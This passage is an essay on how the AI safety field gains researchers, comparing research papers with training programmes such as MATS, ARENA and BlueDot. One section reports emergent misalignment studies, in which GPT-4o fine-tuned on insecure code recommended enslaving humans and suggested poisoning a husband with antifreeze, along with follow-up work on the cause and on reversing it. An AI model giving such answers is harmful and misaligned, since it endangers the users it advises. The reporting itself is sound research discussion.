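The career histories that Bergal collected in 2026 show why it is difficult to name a single cause. Neel Nanda first came across these ideas at 14, through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky had published online. He got to know people in the community at a summer camp and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to work in finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year led to his conversations with researchers at AI companies.

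Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before he chose his year of internships. He thinks his theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute was fairly useless, but an internship at DeepMind made safety research feel like a career he could have. At Anthropic, Chris Olah mentored him, and he found that interpretability suited him very well.

Nanda names no paper among his influences. But Olah had helped create the branch of research that Nanda took up, and without that work, the job Nanda found he was good at would not have existed. The camp, the student group and the career adviser made him willing to try safety research, and the research itself was a reason he stayed.

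Marius Hobbhahn was first drawn in by *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's account of what might happen if machines greatly surpassed human intelligence. The book presents a philosopher's research to a wide audience, so one could credit either research or outreach. Hobbhahn himself stresses a personal grant, which removed his worries about money and a stable career, and MATS, without which he says his organisation, Apollo Research, would definitely not exist. He used his time at MATS to develop a research agenda and find people to start Apollo with. He founded Apollo because of the state of the research, having concluded that AI systems might deceive their developers and that nobody was testing for it.

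Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, ranked the influences that brought him into the field. The effective altruism group he helped run during his physics doctorate in Australia came first, followed by Ord's book *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. Further down was an online reading group, part of an early version of MATS, which introduced him to the work of the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. It led to a period of research in Berkeley with Wentworth as his mentor. An unsuccessful job application to the Center on Long-Term Risk also introduced him to research that influenced him. In a survey, Kidd would count as a recruit of a university group and perhaps of MATS, but the reading group depended on researchers having already written things worth reading.

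Progress in AI has also played a part. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he also became steadily more convinced that the problem was urgent. He now works at Redwood Research.

Most of the people Bergal picked entered the field through effective altruism. She thinks this route was much more common before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. She lists *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as examples of recent work that has reached wide audiences. Coefficient Giving has not published a newer survey to test her impression.

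### How much of the growth came from research

The *counterfactual effect* of a paper or programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. An influence that someone names as important may have had only a small counterfactual effect. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that the people around her at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, although this then led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, who was her colleague when he spoke to Bergal, said he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Six months is worth having if the deadline is short, though it is a small part of a career.

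80,000 Hours credits much of the field's growth to active field-building. Because some of BlueDot's nearly 1,000 alumni working in the field might have joined anyway, it supposes that BlueDot made each of them around 10% more likely to join, which would be equivalent to producing almost 100 careers. At 2%, the total would be about 20 careers, and at 40%, about 400. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, so the example shows that a small team could have a large effect, but not how large BlueDot's effect was.

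Even if we knew exactly who would have joined the field without each influence, we could not say what percentage of the credit belongs to research. Suppose a student joins only if there is a reading group to attend, a good paper for the group to read and a job at the end. Removing any one of these would lose the field a researcher, so each has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, and the effects add up to three even though only one person joined. Now suppose that she had both a student group and an online course, and either would have been enough to persuade her. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though she would not have joined without at least one. A survey that gives everyone four places to fill hides both problems.

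The evidence supports different conclusions about two groups. Among people who joined safety organisations between about 2020 and 2022, field-building and non-technical writing clearly did much of the initial persuading, while research more often gave them something to study and a place to work. Among the researchers who have written most safety papers since 2024, there is little sign of field-building, and the most plausible attractions are earlier papers and the AI models themselves. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The second group is larger if we count papers, but many of its members may work on safety only part of the time, and some may leave after one project.

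A better survey would randomly sample people publishing their first safety paper and ask what they worked on before, which paper, person or event first interested them, and what they would otherwise be doing now. The conference data are public, so these authors would be easy to find. Researchers could check the authors' memories against citations, which would show whether a first safety paper extends a particular earlier one. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* proposes analyzing citation networks as future work.

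A natural way to estimate a training programme's effect is to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. If most of those who missed entered the field within a year anyway, the programme mainly affected participants' skills or how soon they entered. Papers have no admissions process, so estimating their effect would require a comparison with similar researchers who never took up the subject, and no existing survey has reached those researchers.

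## Can papers recruit people who are already researchers?

The best defence of research-led growth is that most people who took up safety research after 2023 must already have been researchers. A trained researcher who reads a paper needs only a reason to change subject and a problem to start on. Machine-learning researchers post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, so readers can start before a journal or conference has accepted the work.

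Some of these readers already supervise researchers, and supervisors are what safety organisations lack most. If a professor with four doctoral students moves the whole group to a safety problem, the field gains a supervisor and four researchers, and somebody else has paid for their training. Sometimes students move before their professors do. Transformer reports that Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who work on language into interpretability.

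Redirecting existing researchers, unlike training new ones, cannot compound forever, because the number of machine-learning researchers is limited. But even in 2025, after several years of fast growth, about 94% of the papers at the three main conferences were not about safety, so the field is nowhere near running out of people to redirect.

### A result that others could repeat in a week

A paper on *emergent misalignment* is a good test of how fast this can happen. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in California, and elsewhere posted it in February 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training it further on a small set of examples. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes, each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer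 that had a security hole, and nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe.

The model wrote insecure code, as trained. But when the team asked it about other things, it recommended enslaving humans, and told a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did.

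Other people could repeat this cheaply. The team released its code and data and, within about a week, published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of 22 follow-up projects, some of which required little more than a different set of training examples. The team advised people with little experience of open models to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where one run on GPT-4o cost about $32. It also recommended training at least a couple of models for each setup because results varied from run to run, but even ten runs would have cost only about $320.

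Some of the people who took this up commented under the list. One had borrowed a powerful graphics card from a friend for a few weeks, and had already found that a small version of the open model Qwen gave misaligned answers a third as often as a larger one. Another fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked it each question five times and saw no misaligned answers. Someone replied that five tries might be too few, since one of the open models in the paper gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, asking a question five times would produce no misaligned answers about 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$).

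Longer follow-ups appeared in June 2025, four months after the paper. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) described a project they did in the final week of ARENA, a training programme for safety engineers. They got misaligned answers from GPT-4o about 6% of the time on the questions where the original team got 20%, though they trained only one model on the insecure code. They also wrote a new dataset of dangerous medical advice, which made a small open model much more misaligned than the insecure code had. That month, researchers at Imperial College London found that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports could produce misaligned answers 40% of the time.

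OpenAI's own researchers took this work furthest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original effect and also produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. To find the cause, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the behaviour particularly well. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

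*Nature* published the original paper in January 2026, eleven months after the preprint. Researchers who waited for the journal version would have started seven months after OpenAI's team finished.

Nobody seems to have counted all the follow-ups, but at least fourteen papers besides the original have "emergent misalignment" in the title. Seven came out between May and November 2026, from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The other seven date from 2025 and appear in the reference lists of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The total number of follow-ups is certainly higher, since many papers on the subject have other titles.

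### Were the followers new to safety?

Citations show that a paper got attention, but they don't show that it recruited anyone. The same was true of citations to the first papers on Feynman diagrams. Repeating a paper's experiment takes more commitment than citing it, but it doesn't prove recruitment either, because people can do it once and leave, or do it as part of a safety job they already have.

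Most of the early followers whose background is known were already in the field or close to it. All nine people on the OpenAI paper worked at OpenAI, and they described the question as an important problem in AI safety. Tennant and her colleagues had enrolled in a safety training programme before they chose the project. Neel Nanda co-wrote a follow-up that ICLR accepted for 2026. The paper gave these people something to work on, which is part of what research-led growth is supposed to do, but it probably did not bring them into the field.

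The clearest example of a newcomer is a commenter on the list of open problems who was "very new to alignment work" and was looking into fine-tuning a model on sexually explicit material because it might be cheap. It is unknown whether this person finished the experiment or stayed in the field.

University groups are harder to classify. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) came from the University of Bonn and a German institute for machine learning. The group searched a million web documents from a model's training data for the origin of the misaligned personas, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The original team had suggested tracing the effect to its training data in this way a year and a half earlier. If nobody in the Bonn group had worked on safety before, this would be a good example of a paper redirecting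 established academics. Names and affiliations aren't enough to establish that for the Bonn group or the Imperial researchers, but their earlier publications would be.

So the emergent misalignment paper is strong evidence that a paper can get trained people working within four months, but only weak evidence that it can attract them from outside the field. That may be partly because the team first announced the result on Twitter and on LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers publish.

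The early work also needed correcting. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputed what the original result meant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, described it as broad but uneven across test questions. Accounts of the week-long ARENA project conflict on a smaller point. One summary reports "small improvements" from a proposed remedy, while Tennant and colleagues state in the longer write-up that the remedy returned models to their original level.

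Several teams independently reached similar conclusions about the mechanism behind emergent misalignment. According to the survey of earlier work in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on different narrow tasks shift in nearly the same internal direction. A fast-moving literature with some errors is probably better than a correct one that starts two years later, provided people go back and check the results.

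### The cost of changing subject

Researchers in other sciences usually stay close to what they know. The economist Kyle Myers studied what it takes to get them to change topics, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists normally propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for projects on a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse.

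*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the grant. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated the price of a change of direction from scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter. When a scientist enters a competition far from their previous work, the money must be worth the trouble. For a 30% change in subject matter, which is common in his data, a scientist would need to expect about $4 million, far more than any of the NIH's usual grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the price of a change that Myers considered qualitatively small at an extra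 $1 million a year. The final version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted grants may still be worth the cost, because they attract more productive scientists.

A preprint offers its readers no money, so these figures look bad for research-led growth. But machine-learning researchers may need less money to change subject. Myers attributes the high cost of moving biomedical scientists to their specialised training, whereas somebody who already fine-tunes language models can start studying emergent misalignment with a new dataset and the same tools. Myers was also surprised that almost no funder pays for the work of changing subject, as opposed to the research that follows. With published code and a list of open problems, researchers have less of that work to do.

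The effect fades, but this matters less than it seems to, at least if timelines are short. If transformative AI is five years away, a researcher who works on safety for four or five years and then returns to an old subject will have stayed in the field for nearly all the time that mattered.

The UK AI Security Institute has used grants to try to move researchers into alignment. Its *Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million and invited applications from people "who may have never considered this topic before". Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful teams, in fields that include economics and cognitive science, received an average of £450,000 each. Myers estimates that sums of that size would only move people who were already close to the subject,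 and it is unclear how many of the applicants fit that description.

### Does changing subject make the work worse?

The largest study of this question is Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They measured how far each paper departed from its author's recent work by comparing the journals that it cited with the journals that the author had cited in the previous three years. If $u$ and $v$ are lists of how often each journal appears in the two sets of references, the size of the pivot is

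$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A paper's pivot ranges from 0, if it cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier work, to 1, if it cites none of those journals.

The researchers then checked whether each paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Their data covered 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 by people with at least five publications. Larger pivots were associated with fewer highly cited papers in 93.5% of the 153 fields, and among both younger and older researchers. When an author moved to a new broad field, the chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by about two percentage points, or roughly 40%.

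Researchers who change subject might have less impact because weaker researchers change subject more often. To test this, Hill and colleagues studied 18,505 scientists who had at least twice cited a paper that was later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that had nothing to do with their own ability. Compared with scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, they moved further from their old work after the retraction, and the impact of their papers fell. This is good evidence that the move itself does harm, but the harm may not be as great for somebody who moves towards an exciting result instead of away from a discredited one.

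COVID-19 was a case of the second kind. In 2020, scientists published about 95,500 papers closely related to the disease, nearly all of them on a subject that had not existed a year earlier. They did not wait for grants, and COVID papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a funder, however far the scientists had moved from their earlier research. They also worked in larger teams, with 1.5 more co-authors than was normal in their fields, and unusually often with new collaborators. The penalty still appeared, and it remained large after adjusting for team size, new collaborators, funding, career stage and the impact of the scientists' earlier work.

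The pandemic suggests that the price Myers estimated depends on the circumstances. Scientists who would want $4 million to study a slightly different cancer switched to much more distant topics for little or no money when the new problem was urgent and had everyone's attention. AI safety has never had attention on that scale. If it ever does, papers that show outsiders where to start will be much more valuable than they are now.

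In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous evaluator praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards or changing tastes at journals might explain part of the result. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field, although the penalty appears with fields too. Pivots are harder to measure in computer science because its researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, which can make researchers look as if they have changed subject when they have not. Three small computing fields show no penalty, but the larger ones do.

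Even taken at face value, the penalty is not a strong reason for a machine-learning researcher to avoid switching to safety. Suppose the chance of a highly cited paper falls from 5% to 3%. If such a paper on safety is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as one on the old subject ($5/3 \approx 1.7$), switching is worthwhile immediately. Anyone who takes the risks of advanced AI seriously will think the ratio is much higher.

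Computer scientists can change subject in large numbers. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 papers on language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 came to the subject from parts of computer science outside language processing. As with safety papers, both earlier research and the new models may have drawn them in.

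### Access to models

An academic who wants to move into AI safety may not have access to the leading models. According to Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that without access their work can seem less relevant. Access also varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

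Research on emergent misalignment shows how much access to models matters. The basic experiment cost $32, but it worked best on GPT-4o, so outsiders depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's service rejected the ARENA team's medical dataset, so the team had to use a small open model instead. OpenAI's researchers could repeat the experiment on versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training, and could search GPT-4o's internals for the features responsible. The Bonn group got similar results from a similar analysis of four open models, but fourteen months later. Academics could still study the subject, but lack of access restricted which questions they could answer and probably slowed them down.

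### Who still writes papers?

Research-led growth also needs researchers to write up their work, and those who expect advanced AI soonest have the least patience for doing so. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

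Researchers also have reasons other than short timelines for not publishing papers. In 2023 Krueger listed the explanations that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them. From around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind also tightened control over what their staff could publish as they turned to commercial products. A former OpenAI employee recalled wondering why he should put time into work that might never be cleared for publication.

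Many researchers publish on LessWrong instead, which is faster and often brings detailed comments within days. This works well for readers already in the field, but it is least likely to reach established academics, the people the field could recruit fastest. They are unlikely to follow the forum and may be put off by what else is on it. Krueger has warned that some claims there lead such academics to conclude that the forum's users are confident about things they do not understand. Language researchers also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and keep rediscovering existing methods.

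The number of safety papers at conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, so safety research is not disappearing from them. The worry is only that the people who know most about the problems may leave others to write the papers. Transformer's evidence comes from interviews and concerns a fairly small community.

Whether a paper is worth writing depends on how much time is left. Suppose that writing up a result properly takes two months, and that each paper has a 10% chance of attracting one equally able researcher who would otherwise have done no safety work. Suppose this researcher starts contributing four months after the paper appears, as the first followers of emergent misalignment did. If transformative AI is $T$ months away, the expected gain is $0.1 \times (T - 6)$ months of work, which exceeds the two months spent writing only if $T$ is above 26. With five years left, the expected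 gain is 5.4 months. With two years left, it is 1.8 months, so Hilton's impatient researcher would be roughly right to skip the paper if recruitment were the only reason to write it. The 10% is a guess, and at 20% the paper would be worth writing if more than 16 months remained.

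## Are outreach and training programmes faster?

A researcher could spend two months recruiting instead of writing up a result. A workshop organiser can choose whom to invite and introduce them to the field in a weekend, without waiting for the right reader to find a paper. How soon participants contribute depends on how long the programme took to set up and how much they still have to learn.

### The multiplier argument

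Field-builders use the name "multiplier argument" for the comparison in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* between a little direct work and a friend's whole career of it. If transformative AI arrives partway through that career, the friend is worth less, so the comparison needs a deadline. Suppose that someone gives up a year of research for field-building, and that $n$ people enter the field who would otherwise have stayed out. Each is $q$ times as productive as the recruiter and starts contributing $L$ years from now. If transformative AI is $T$ years away, the year was well spent when

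$$n \times q \times (T - L) > 1$$

If recruits are as able as the recruiter and start after one year, then with five years left the recruiter needs only a one-in-four chance of bringing in one person to break even. With two years left, breaking even takes one recruit, and with eighteen months left, it takes two. So a short deadline weakens the argument, but not by much until the last couple of years. Less able recruits weaken it too, because it takes twice as many if they are half as productive as the recruiter.

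The argument assumes that able people can be persuaded and that the research they would give up is not too valuable. Nearly all of Asya Bergal's evidence, which comes from her team's surveys and the career histories she collected, is about persuasion. She offers only her own and her colleagues' judgement on the value of the lost research, and she writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

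Her claim that many marginal hires would do more good in field-building therefore rests mostly on intuition. She applies it to hires at well-known safety employers, including Apollo Research, the evaluation group METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that people who could found a capacity-building organisation should strongly consider it, but he did not know how many of these hires could do so. The work suits people who are enterprising, sociable and good at logistics, and organisations that hire for research skill don't select for those traits. However, Bergal finds that programmes and events can do a lot of good without being exceptional, whereas most written or video content reaches hardly anyone.

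Bergal also has a professional interest in the answer, because she makes grants for this work. She moved into this grantmaking full-time because she thought it was several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as funding technical research. She says the gap looks smaller now, because technical research offers better opportunities than it did in 2021. Coefficient Giving has 11 people on its capacity-building team, a third of its AI grantmaking staff. The team gave away $150 million in 2025, or about $136,000 for each of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field that year, though some of the money went to work on other risks.

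An essay by Chris Strahle, published by BlueDot Impact in October 2026, goes further with its title, "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent". Not everyone can take this advice, since recruits are useful only if enough of them eventually stop recruiting and do the technical work.

### From application to job

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme at MATS, a mentored fellowship. According to its analysis of its own selection (MATS, 2026), MATS used language models first to remove applicants who fell short of a minimum standard, then to score the rest on research skill, technical ability and soft skills. About 600 went forward and chose particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every eighteen people who had applied.

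The fellows then spend about three months on a research project. MATS gives each of them a research manager as well as a mentor. It has also required them to write a plan, a month into the in-person phase, explaining which danger their project addresses and how it would help. In Anthropic's four-month fellowship, mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. Some fellows stay on for several more months. By the end, fellows have a piece of research to show employers, a mentor who can recommend them and friends in the field.

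The summer programme ended in August, a little over seven months after applications closed on 18 January. MATS's first autumn programme was faster, taking just under six months from the application deadline on 7 June to the final day on 4 December. ARENA's course for engineers took four months from the opening of applications to the last day, of which only five weeks were teaching.

A fellowship is thus much faster than a doctorate, but many fellows have already done part of the slow training. MATS accepts people without machine-learning experience, but in practice applicants need some tangible research output to get in, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. Of the early alumni who responded to a survey, 40% had a master's degree and 20% a doctorate. The emergent misalignment paper likewise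 had people at work within four months because they were already trained. A good paper and a good fellowship are about equally quick for people who can already do research, but anyone who can't still has to learn how.

### What participants do afterwards

MATS reports that its first 446 fellows co-wrote more than 150 papers, that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded a startup in the area. According to another MATS notice, the 80% figure covers only people who finished before 2025. More recent fellows have had less time to find jobs, so their figure may be lower. MATS also found that within about five months of a 2024 extension programme, 61% of participants were working on safety full-time and another 22% were doing some safety work.

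Other programmes report similar success. Constellation says over 80% of the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley, now work full-time in AI safety. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on safety full-time.

BlueDot Impact offers much shorter courses to far more people, and says that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. At that rate, 2,500 of its 10,000 alumni would have got such roles, but fewer than 1,000 alumni have full-time jobs in the field. Either BlueDot counts many jobs outside the field or its recent graduates have done much better than earlier ones.

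| Programme | Intake | Length | Stipend and computing per person | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 offers | 12 weeks | $27,000 | 80% of pre-2025 graduates work in safety or security |
| Astra | Not stated | 5 months | About $117,000 | Over 80% of first cohort work in safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 since early 2025 | 4 months | About $125,000 | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
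| ARENA, summer 2026 | 26 finished | 5 weeks | Not stated | 6 had safety jobs arranged |
| BlueDot courses | Over 10,000 alumni | 25–40 hours | No stipend given | 25% in "impactful roles" within 6 months |

The cost column excludes staff, offices and mentors' time, and for MATS also housing, meals and travel. The Anthropic figure adds about $15,000 a month for computing to the weekly stipend given in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The Astra figure is for fellows doing experiments, who also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

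These outcomes don't show what participants would have done otherwise. Six of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 finished with full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Eight participants had already done AI safety work or research. On average, participants thought it would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, so by that estimate the course saved them less than five weeks. One said that its main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many participants felt the same, 9.6 weeks is too low, because some would never have finished on their own.

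In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety examined the published evidence for 17 programmes, including all those in the table. None published a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants, or specified before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Funders may have better private evaluations, but outsiders cannot check them.

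In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS heard from 72 people, 46% of those who had completed its first four programmes. Of these respondents, 78% worked on alignment. If none of the people who did not reply worked on alignment, the share among all alumni of those programmes would be 36%. Of those who answered, 78% thought a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. MATS treats a 2025 survey as an upper bound on its effect, because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. In that survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, while 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV does less for the field than a new skill, because part of its effect is to help one candidate get a job that another would otherwise have taken.

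BlueDot estimated the effect of its 2022 alignment course, which cost £440 for each of its 342 participants. Afterwards, 105 more of them were working on AI safety than when the course began, and BlueDot credited about 20 of those moves to the course. That is roughly £7,500 for each extra person, which is cheap if BlueDot's estimate is right. Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Of more than 600 people from nine of the more advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other.

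MATS is well placed to compare applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who narrowly missed out, because its selection is fairly noisy. Depending on the cohort, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. A coding test that helped people get in did not predict their ratings. The roughly 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026 were therefore probably not much worse than the last ones admitted. Some rejected applicants apply again, so rejection evidently does not drive everyone out of the field.

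A programme that only gets people into safety work sooner can still be worth running, especially if time is short. Suppose that in a cohort of 120, 12 people would otherwise never have worked on safety, and another 60 start six months sooner. Over thirty-year careers, the 12 add 360 years of work and the 60 add 30, so the earlier starts hardly matter. If transformative AI arrives five years after the programme, the 12 add only 60 years, and the earlier starts account for a third of the benefit. If it arrives after two years, the 12 add 24 years, and more than half of the benefit comes from people who would have joined anyway. The missing comparison groups therefore matter less on short timelines, provided that programmes save their participants several months. A saving of five weeks, as with ARENA, would be worth much less.

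### How long a programme takes to build

Somebody has to design a programme, find money and mentors, and run it once before it can grow. MATS ran its pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Its first four programmes, up to summer 2023, had about 157 alumni, judging by the survey's response rate. The total reached 446 by January 2026, and MATS began running three programmes a year only in autumn 2026. Three cohorts of 120 would be 360 people a year, so MATS needed nearly five years to reach a yearly intake larger than the total from its first two years. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts as MATS grew. That is mildly reassuring about quality, though mentors may only be comparing fellows with one another.

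In 2025, applications to MATS from prospective fellows were growing by 80% a year and those from prospective mentors by 120%, but the number of researchers put to work was growing by only about 25%.

If someone starts planning a fellowship in December 2026 and takes six months to design it, the first fellows would finish around the end of 2027 on MATS's timetable. Adding a cohort to an existing programme or running a weekend retreat is quicker, and Bergal notes that people have often started successful projects of this kind alongside other work. Full-time Stanford students started MATS, for example. For planning, Kidd uses Metaculus forecasts that give a median date of about 2033 for AGI and a 20% chance that it arrives by 2028. On those forecasts, a new fellowship would probably have several years to be useful.

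### Recruiting people in mid-career

Experienced professionals could shorten the delay because they have already spent years learning a job, but most programmes suit them poorly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) points out that an established professional who joins a fellowship must leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. It proposes identifying strong candidates by their track records, inviting them to a short workshop, paying for their move with a grant, and then matching them with co-founders or employers.

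A workshop called Praxis has tried the first steps with champion debaters. The organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly rather than taking applications. Guests read some material beforehand, including *AI 2027*, and then spent two days in talks and discussions with people from the field. The organisers are now helping interested guests apply for jobs, but it is not yet known how many will take one.

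The proposal estimates that a professional could learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. A commenter was sceptical, except perhaps for roles such as operations, where people can learn the basics first and the rest on the job. The commenter also suggested that the difficulty of entering through a fellowship may usefully select for commitment, and worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt a bad strategy. A week seems far too short for research unless the recruit already works in machine learning. It is more plausible for management or communications, because a good manager already has most of the necessary skills.

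That would make direct recruitment fastest in the jobs that existing programmes serve least. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though people in the field broadly agree that research is not its most neglected career. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now did exceptional work on the risks of advanced AI. Another had met dozens of people in other worthy occupations who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills and interests.

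### What a model of student programmes assumes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried to estimate how much research various student programmes would produce per dollar. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, done now and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI hard to fool with misleading inputs. The expected number of units from one participant is

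$$s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, k(t)\, dt$$

Here $s$ is the expected value of the participant's eventual role and $a$ is their ability. Inside the integral, $h$ is the amount of research done at time $t$, $r$ is its relevance, $p$ is the participant's productivity compared with their peak, $d$ is a discount for later work, and $k$ is the chance that they are still in AI. A programme's benefit is its participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

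| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
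| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last two rows are hypothetical and rather generous. In both, each researcher is ten times as able as the average and moves from work irrelevant to safety to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Even so, the undergraduate stipends come out twice as cost-effective as the scientist.

The figures depend heavily on guesses. The Center got most of its inputs second-hand from people who had thought about them briefly, then adjusted them for consistency. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to comment. The Center says the estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research topics matter. It also counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, which lowers the estimate for any programme that mainly produces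 engineers.

Delay also greatly lowers the model's estimates, because the Center assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is postponed. After the Center adjusted for this, for people leaving AI and for their lower productivity early on, its estimate of research years per $1 million fell from 2,800 to 140 for the student group and from 18,000 to 340 for the stipends. The student group's estimate fell least because some of its members were already doctoral students.

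A discount of 20% a year still reduces the value of later research much less than a deadline would. With the discount, research done ten years from now is worth about 11% as much as research done today ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), but it may be worth nothing if transformative AI arrives in five years. If a student starts in two years and is equally productive throughout a long career, about half of the discounted value comes after year five ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). This share is larger for the model's undergraduates, since most of their value comes from the chance that they will become scientists or professors, usually after a doctorate. Under a five-year deadline, most of the stipends' benefit would disappear while the scientist's year of work would keep its full value, so the scientist would probably be the better investment.

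These estimates therefore support outreach to students if timelines are long, but offer little support for it if timelines are short, unless undergraduates can contribute without a doctorate. Some clearly can, as the quick cases in Bergal's experience show, but the model assigns little value to such contributions.

### Programmes need research

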